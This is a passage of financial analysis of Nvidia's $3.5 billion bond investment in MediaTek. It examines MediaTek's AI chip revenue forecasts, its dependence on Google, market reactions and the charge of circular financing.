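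NT$4,315 a share looks cheap at 10 to 14 times earnings only because those are forecast earnings for 2028. The broker with the NT$6,250 target expected earnings of NT$73.57 a share in 2026, which puts NT$4,315 at about 59 times that year's earnings. Profit in 2028 would have to be four to six times that 2026 estimate to match the Morgan Stanley and Goldman forecasts.

KGI expected MediaTek to earn NT$1,040 billion of gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of the chips) in 2028. If MediaTek did so while keeping operating costs at the consensus level of NT$348 billion, it would earn just under NT$400 a share after tax, close to Goldman's forecast. Goldman may have reasoned differently, but the example shows how much the forecasts depend on costs. If costs were higher and sales also fell short, earnings would be far lower.

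### MediaTek's AI chip targets

MediaTek raised its forecasts for AI chip revenue three times in a year.

| Date | Revenue expected in 2026 | Aim for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | "Multiple billions" |
| April 2026 | $2 billion | 10–15% of a $70–80 billion market, or $7–12 billion |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | 15–20% of an $80 billion market, or $12–16 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter alone | About $16 billion, or 20% of the market |

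The 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025), and the April figures come from TrendForce (2026). Articles that describe MediaTek's aim as up to 15% of the market, or $12 billion, use the April target. MediaTek raised that target a month before Nvidia agreed to buy the bonds, so the deal cannot explain the increase.

In October MediaTek narrowed its forecast to the top of the range it had given in July. *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Rick Tsai, expected the first AI chip program alone to bring in about $16 billion in 2027. That would average $4 billion a quarter, 60% more than MediaTek expects in the fourth quarter of 2026.

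The analyst Cai Qinglong (蔡慶龍) thinks this is realistic. According to SETN's *看好聯發科！第四季拉貨跳升*, Cai expects the cloud customer's shipments to double in 2027 and MediaTek to supply half of them.

### Revenue from Google and from NVLink Fusion

The targets for 2026 and 2027 depend on Google. MediaTek describes its first customer only as a large American cloud company, but Taipei Times (2026) cites reports that the chip is a Google TPU, and KGI treats this as settled. Because Tsai expects the first program to deliver the full $16 billion in 2027, that year's target does not depend on NVLink Fusion sales.

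NVLink Fusion is unlikely to bring MediaTek much revenue before the second half of 2028. MediaTek was already designing its second AI chip in the spring of 2026 and plans to begin high-volume production nearly two years later, in the first quarter of 2028. On a similar schedule, a chip ordered in September 2026 would reach production in mid-2028.

MediaTek has also won a second customer for its AI chips, with the first revenue due in 2028, according to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026). MediaTek has not named the customer or disclosed the order's size. The customer may have come through Nvidia, but in July, before the deal, KGI already expected MediaTek to win business from SpaceX.

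The deal could still bring MediaTek more than chip orders. 吳 points out that MediaTek, which used to offer customers a single chip, is now competing to help build whole data-center systems. That might raise sales per customer after 2028, but analysts have little basis for a forecast until a customer chooses the platform.

### Doubts about the forecasts

The most serious doubt is MediaTek's dependence on Google. MediaTek expects $2.5 billion from Google's chip in the fourth quarter, about 37% of its total forecast revenue. If Google delays a TPU or gives more of the work to Broadcom or Marvell, MediaTek will have no other AI chip to make up the lost sales before 2028. The second customer would reduce that risk, but too late to help MediaTek meet its 2027 target.

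Advanced packaging could also hold MediaTek back. Packaging joins the several pieces of silicon in a large AI chip, and a fault at that stage can ruin all of them. Taipei Times reports that MediaTek works with both TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, and Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, which should enter volume production in 2028.

MediaTek has repeatedly tried to reassure investors about Intel's process. On its 31 July earnings call, it said the yield was already very good (Liu, 2026, *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp*). Three months later, management responded to rumors about the yield and a delay to the second chip (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*). It said production was on track for the first quarter of 2028.

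The schedule had slipped slightly by then. Futurum Group's *MediaTek Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by AI ASIC Ramp Visibility* gives the end of 2027 as the target for mass production. A delay of a few months is normal for a chip this complex, but KGI's forecast of 4 million Humufish chips in 2028 assumed production would start in the last quarter of 2027.

The broker with the NT$5,500 target worried about a near-term shortage of production capacity. Tsai answered that MediaTek was working with suppliers to get more capacity, and that the money from the bonds had made it easier to secure important components.

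Phone sales are weaker than MediaTek's forecast of a 15% fall for 2026. In the third quarter, worldwide smartphone shipments fell 20% from a year earlier to 254.7 million, the lowest third-quarter figure since 2013, according to Omdia data in *스마트폰 한파 맞은 AP 양강…미디어텍·퀄컴, AI·車로 돌파구* (박, 2026). Oppo's shipments fell 39%, Vivo's 33% and Xiaomi's 29%.

MediaTek (2026) said it was raising prices to cover higher costs and expected to win more of the market for expensive phones in 2027. KGI predicted no recovery in the phone market that year, but thought MediaTek could win orders for Samsung's best phones. Shivani Parashar, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted by 박, called the weakness in phones a short-term concern and expected growth in other products to make up for it.

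No NVLink Fusion customer has been named. This matters less to the 2027 forecasts than to the argument that Nvidia's investment made MediaTek more valuable. The main counterargument is Huang's assurance that some customers had committed to the platform. According to Blackwood, MediaTek also supports UALink, the rival open standard. MediaTek is therefore unlikely to have promised to use only Nvidia's links, and it can serve customers who want to avoid them.

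Tsai said in October that demand for AI would keep growing "for sure", though the rate might vary, according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). But the forecasts for 2028 require very fast growth, so demand could rise every year and still leave MediaTek's earnings far below NT$300 a share.

### Suppliers that could gain

Analysts also expected some of MediaTek's suppliers to benefit, according to an Economic Daily News report cited by TrendForce. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and MediaTek's main chips, so it would earn money whichever design customers chose. ASE and Sigurd Microelectronics, which package chips, already work with all of these companies. The case for TSMC is strongest, but the deal may add little to its sales if custom chips replace GPUs it would have made anyway. Packaging companies would gain only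 if MediaTek's new orders used their services, and Intel may take some of that work.

### Checking the forecasts against MediaTek's results

MediaTek's third-quarter results were better than KGI had predicted in July, but its revenue guidance for the fourth quarter was slightly lower than KGI's forecast.

| Measure | KGI's July forecast | MediaTek's result or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | NT$153.6 billion | NT$168.1 billion |
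| Third-quarter earnings per share | NT$15.80 | NT$17.50 |
| Fourth-quarter revenue | NT$223.1 billion | NT$210.1–221.8 billion |
| Fourth-quarter operating costs, as a share of revenue | 28.8% | 24–28% |

AI chips, which MediaTek only began shipping in September, contributed little to its third-quarter success. Revenue from Smart Edge Platforms, its division for products such as tablets, PCs, cars and modems, rose 63% from a year earlier and made up 58% of the total, while phone revenue fell 17%.

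The cost guidance supports analysts who thought KGI was too pessimistic about spending. SETN's *聯發科Q4怎麼看？* gives a target of up to 20% for MediaTek's 2027 operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. KGI expected 16.7%, and the consensus was 21%.

Blackwood calculates that MediaTek's fourth-quarter guidance includes about NT$137 billion of revenue from everything except the AI chip, 18% less than the company's total revenue in the third quarter. The like-for-like fall may be a little smaller, because the third-quarter total includes revenue from the first AI chips.

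The consensus forecast for phones also looks too high. Ansari reported that analysts expected NT$302 billion of mobile revenue in 2026. MediaTek's quarterly figures suggest that phones brought in about NT$197 billion in the first nine months. To meet the forecast, they would need to bring in about NT$105 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with NT$62 billion in the third.

MediaTek was also spending heavily to prepare for AI chip production. Its inventories rose 56% in three months to NT$153.5 billion, already more than KGI had expected for the end of the year, and its operations used more cash than they brought in. Cash and short-term investments rose to NT$278.3 billion, but they would have fallen without the money from the bonds. Blackwood thinks MediaTek probably built up the inventories for the fourth-quarter increase in production. If so, they should soon turn into sales, unless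 Google takes fewer chips than planned.

MediaTek's October sales were NT$55.0 billion, 0.7% less than in September, SETN reported. The company would need to average about NT$77.5 billion in November and December, 41% more than in October, to reach the bottom of its guidance for the quarter. Analysts kept their quarterly forecast of about NT$220 billion because they expected large AI chip shipments in those two months. MediaTek is due to publish its November sales on 10 December.

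## How American investors and analysts responded

Nvidia's shares rose slightly on 31 August, the day it announced the deal with MediaTek. The 4.57% fall to $217.55 that one news aggregator reported happened on Friday 28 August, the previous trading day.

Nvidia's 4.57% fall to $217.55 came on Friday 28 August. The stock had closed at $227.98 on Thursday, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Aug. 27* (2026), and a 4.57% fall from that price gives almost exactly $217.55. The Dutch news agency ANP also reported a 4.6% fall on Friday, in *Wall Street sluit lager na toespraak Warsh, Nvidia bij verliezers* (2026).

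Nvidia closed more than 1% higher on Monday, while the Dow Jones index fell 0.70%, the S&P 500 0.33% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.12%, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Overnight US stocks* (2026). A price panel beside ABC Bourse's *Nvidia investit 3,5 milliards de dollars dans MediaTek* (2026) showed a smaller rise of 0.72%, to $219.28, possibly because the price was from earlier in the day.

American investors still had time to respond that Monday, but Taiwan's market had already closed. ABC Bourse published its article at 11:12 a.m. New York time, almost five hours before U.S. trading ended.

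### What moved Nvidia's shares

Friday's fall followed one of the largest one-day gains any company has made. Nvidia's shares had risen almost 9% on Thursday after strong quarterly results, adding $442 billion to its market value, so some shareholders probably sold to take profits. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, also hinted at higher interest rates on Friday. The estimated probability of a September rate increase rose from about 35% to 57.5%, according to E*TRADE's *Stocks mixed into month-end* (2026).

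Nvidia's shares rose on Monday despite bad news for shares in general. The United States and Iran had exchanged strikes over the weekend, and American crude oil rose 2.8%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 4.75% for the first time since January 2025.

Even without the right date, it is hard to blame the deal for the fall, because the deal was so small by comparison. Thursday's gain implies that Nvidia was worth about $5.5 trillion at the close. A fall of 4.57% therefore removed about $250 billion, or some 70 times what Nvidia lent MediaTek. If the bonds had become worthless overnight, the loss would have been about 15 cents per Nvidia share, or 0.07%. Investors could in theory have sold because of what the loan suggested about Nvidia's strategy, but they would have had to see it as very bad news to cause a fall this large.

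Monday's rise in Nvidia's shares is equally poor evidence that investors approved of the deal. MediaTek's market value rose by about $20 billion the next day. If the partnership had been worth the same amount to Nvidia, Nvidia's shares should have gained only about 0.4%, too little to detect in a week when they moved by 4.6% on one day and 8.7% on another.

Later prices are even less useful for judging how investors responded to the deal. Gains by large technology companies lifted American shares on Wednesday 2 September after a weak start to the week, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/2/2026* (2026). In *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press that falls in Nvidia and other AI shares on 4 December wiped out the American market's gains for the week. By then, Nvidia had published another set of results, and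 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and returned.

### Broadcom, Marvell and the competition for custom chips

Broadcom and Marvell are the American companies with the most to lose if MediaTek succeeds in custom AI chips. Marvell's shares fell more than 10% on 28 August, the Friday before the deal was announced. ANP attributes the fall to Marvell's forecast of a lower profit margin than investors expected, despite record revenue. The shares had risen 170% since January, so many holders had gains to protect.

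Broadcom was due to publish results on 2 September, two days after the announcement, so any change in its share price over that week would reflect investors' reactions to those results as well as their views on MediaTek.

Share prices in Taiwan give a better hint of what investors thought about competition. Alchip, which designs custom chips and also offers NVLink Fusion, rose 4.91% on 1 September, according to Focus Taiwan. Investors who expected MediaTek to take Alchip's orders would have had reason to sell. Kevin Su, an analyst at Hua Nan Securities, said the cooperation had improved investors' mood about AI. Buyers apparently expected more custom-chip work for all the designers, though the whole market was rising, which may explain part of Alchip's gain.

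The deal threatens Broadcom more clearly than Marvell, at least judging by what Nvidia could gain. Marvell and MediaTek both offer NVLink Fusion, so Nvidia may sell the same links if a customer moves its chip design from Marvell to MediaTek. Broadcom promotes its own way of connecting AI chips, so an order that moves from Broadcom to MediaTek could bring Nvidia new business.

That extra business is not guaranteed. SiliconANGLE reports that MediaTek's customers can choose from a catalog of networking technologies, to which NVLink Fusion will be added. Nvidia has to compete on merit, mainly speed. According to SiliconANGLE, NVLink is more than ten times as fast as a standard version of PCIe 6.0, a common connection between computer components.

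### The charge of circular financing

Within hours of the announcement, Rooprai wrote for Reuters that the loan "could add to growing investor concerns about circular financing in the AI sector". Rooprai called it the latest example of Nvidia helping to finance businesses that build products and infrastructure around its technology, but did not name any investor who objected to the MediaTek deal. Benzinga's *Nvidia's $3.5 Billion MediaTek Deal Revives the 'Circular Financing' Debate* (2026) also attributes the criticism to unnamed critics.

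Investors had good reason to be alert to circular financing, because Nvidia was considering a far larger commitment. In late July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an Ohio data center project for OpenAI. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% late that morning. Axios said Nvidia was using its cash to support customers that were losing large amounts of money, and warned of risks to the whole financial system.

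A guarantor pays only if the borrower fails to, so the $250 billion isn't directly comparable with the $3.5 billion Nvidia invested in MediaTek. But $250 billion is more than Nvidia's revenue for two quarters, and much of the money would presumably be spent on Nvidia's own equipment.

Huang rejected the charge in the Bloomberg interview that Ehsan covered, saying that Nvidia and MediaTek run separate businesses. That is true but only partly answers the charge, because OpenAI and Nvidia also run separate businesses, and a loan between independent companies can still come back to the lender as sales. Huang's point is stronger if he means that MediaTek makes its money from its own products and customers, which the accounts support.

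### Following the money

Suppose Nvidia lends a cloud company $1 billion and the company spends it all on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia gets its cash back and records $1 billion of revenue when it delivers the GPUs, and the company still owes it $1 billion. If the company later fails and repays nothing, Nvidia has in effect given the GPUs away. Until then, Nvidia's sales look stronger than they would if customers could spend only their own money.

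The MediaTek loan works differently at almost every step.

| | Customer borrowing from Nvidia to buy GPUs | MediaTek |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's finances | Often loss-making | Profitable, with cash and short-term investments worth twice the issue at the end of 2025 |
| What the loan pays for | Nvidia's products | Materials, probably mostly for Google's TPUs |
| When Nvidia gains sales | On delivery of the GPUs | Probably from mid-2028, if customers choose NVLink Fusion |
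| Who pays for those sales | The borrower, with Nvidia's money | Mainly MediaTek's customers |

Most of the $3.5 billion should end up with companies that make substrates, wafers and other supplies, but some could return to Nvidia. *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* (Patrizio, 2026) describes MediaTek as licensing Nvidia's technology, and MediaTek may also have to buy chiplets or parts for them. The companies have not published any fees or prices.

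Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July was $96.22 billion, according to CommBank's *Wall Street steady before Nvidia beats expectations* (2026). Even if MediaTek spent the entire loan on Nvidia's products within a year, it would account for only about 0.9% of Nvidia's annual sales at that quarter's rate. For the DGX Spark, Nvidia probably pays MediaTek instead.

Nvidia would almost certainly have earned its current revenue without the loan. Huang told analysts in August that demand was well above what Nvidia could supply. In a shortage, a customer who orders GPUs with borrowed money mostly gets ones that another customer would have bought, so the loan adds little to total sales.

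The GPU shortage is a weaker defense of Nvidia's financing in general than of its investment in MediaTek. Some customers waiting for GPUs may depend on loans or guarantees from Nvidia, and their orders make the shortage look larger. MediaTek isn't waiting for GPUs, so it doesn't add to that problem.

The loan's effect on future sales of NVLink Fusion is harder to judge. MediaTek was already on the platform when its board approved the financing budget in July, so it could probably have borrowed elsewhere and offered NVLink Fusion anyway. But Nvidia may already have been negotiating with MediaTek by then, and the loan may have secured a stronger commitment. If so, the loan will have contributed to a few of Nvidia's sales after 2028, though those sales will still depend on customer demand.

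### Where the concern still applies

Nvidia's financing could become circular through a third company. Patrizio lists OpenAI among the companies developing their own chips. If Nvidia guaranteed an AI developer's data center and the developer filled it with NVLink Fusion chips designed by MediaTek, Nvidia would have financed both the designer and the buyer. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why it matters to investors who the first customers are and how they are paying. Sales to a highly profitable cloud company would be much more reassuring than sales to a developer that relies on Nvidia's credit.

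News of Nvidia's investment helped push up MediaTek's shares on 1 September, which raised the value of Nvidia's right to convert the bonds into shares. Nvidia therefore made a paper gain partly from announcing its own purchase. The gain was small and did not last, but the same effect could matter more across dozens of investments, especially in small companies whose value depends heavily on Nvidia's approval.

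Critics cited by Benzinga raise the broader concern that Nvidia's commitments could spread losses among its partners if companies adopt AI more slowly than expected. MediaTek's bonds carry some of this risk, because a slump in AI spending would cut Nvidia's sales and probably also make its right to convert the bonds worthless. Nvidia would still expect MediaTek to repay it, which it could not count on from a loss-making borrower. The MediaTek loan therefore adds little to the danger, and the guarantees are a greater concern for investors.

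### A sound purchase or a defensive one

Joe Tigay, who manages the Rational Equity Armor Fund, gave Benzinga the most detailed case for the deal. He does not accept the circular financing label for Nvidia's investments in general. He considers the MediaTek loan "less circular than Nvidia financing a customer", because it helps MediaTek develop products that extend Nvidia's platform. He adds that Nvidia is still using its balance sheet to speed up the growth of its partner network.

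Tigay also likes the structure, which gives Nvidia a lender's protection, a possible gain on the shares and a stronger partner, without having to buy the company. The earlier valuation of the bonds supports this view, because it suggests that Nvidia did not have to overpay to help a partner.

Two parts of Tigay's argument are weaker. He says the money lets MediaTek build chips compatible with Nvidia's systems, but MediaTek was not short of money, and KGI expects most of the proceeds to support production for Google. He also argues that Nvidia should invest heavily now because it would fail anyway if AI failed. Shareholders might conclude the opposite. If Nvidia's main business already depends on AI, cash kept outside AI would be most valuable should AI fail.

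Patrizio, writing for the trade publication Network World, sees the investment as a response to the threat from large customers' own chips. He argues that Nvidia is offering to connect these chips to the rest of its equipment rather than fight them. He thinks the offer also helps lock customers in, since NVLink Fusion will not connect to processors from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

The two views are compatible, because a defensive investment can also be a good one. Whether this investment is good depends on what Nvidia's customers would have done otherwise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer spends $100 on a complete Nvidia system, with $70 going to GPUs and $30 to links, networking and other parts. If the customer was going to leave Nvidia entirely, NVLink Fusion saves $30 of sales. If it would have kept buying GPUs but now switches away from them because doing so is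 easy, Nvidia loses $70 of sales.

On those figures, Nvidia's sales rise only if more than 70% of the platform's customers would have left anyway. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have been designing chips for years and will probably continue whatever Nvidia does. Smaller cloud companies with no chip team are less likely to leave on their own, and MediaTek's service is aimed partly at them. Losing some of these customers does Nvidia little harm while GPUs are scarce, because other buyers will take the GPUs. The risk grows if supply catches up with demand, which could well happen before the first MediaTek chips with NVLink Fusion arrive in 2028.

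Benzinga concludes that the verdict on Nvidia's investments will depend on whether AI demand continues to justify the spending. Continued demand is a fair test of whether the investments make money, but a poor test of whether they are circular. Loans to customers can inflate a supplier's sales and still be repaid in full if the boom lasts, while a loan to a company that buys nothing from the lender can lose money without having inflated the lender's sales.

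The bonds could also be seen as insurance against the success of custom chips, since they gain value when MediaTek does well, but they are far too small to protect Nvidia's shareholders. A 10% rise in MediaTek's shares adds roughly $200 million to the bonds' value, while a 1% fall in Nvidia's shares, at their 31 August price, removes more than $50 billion from Nvidia's market value. The jump in MediaTek's shares when Huang resigned in November gave some support to the view of the bonds as insurance.
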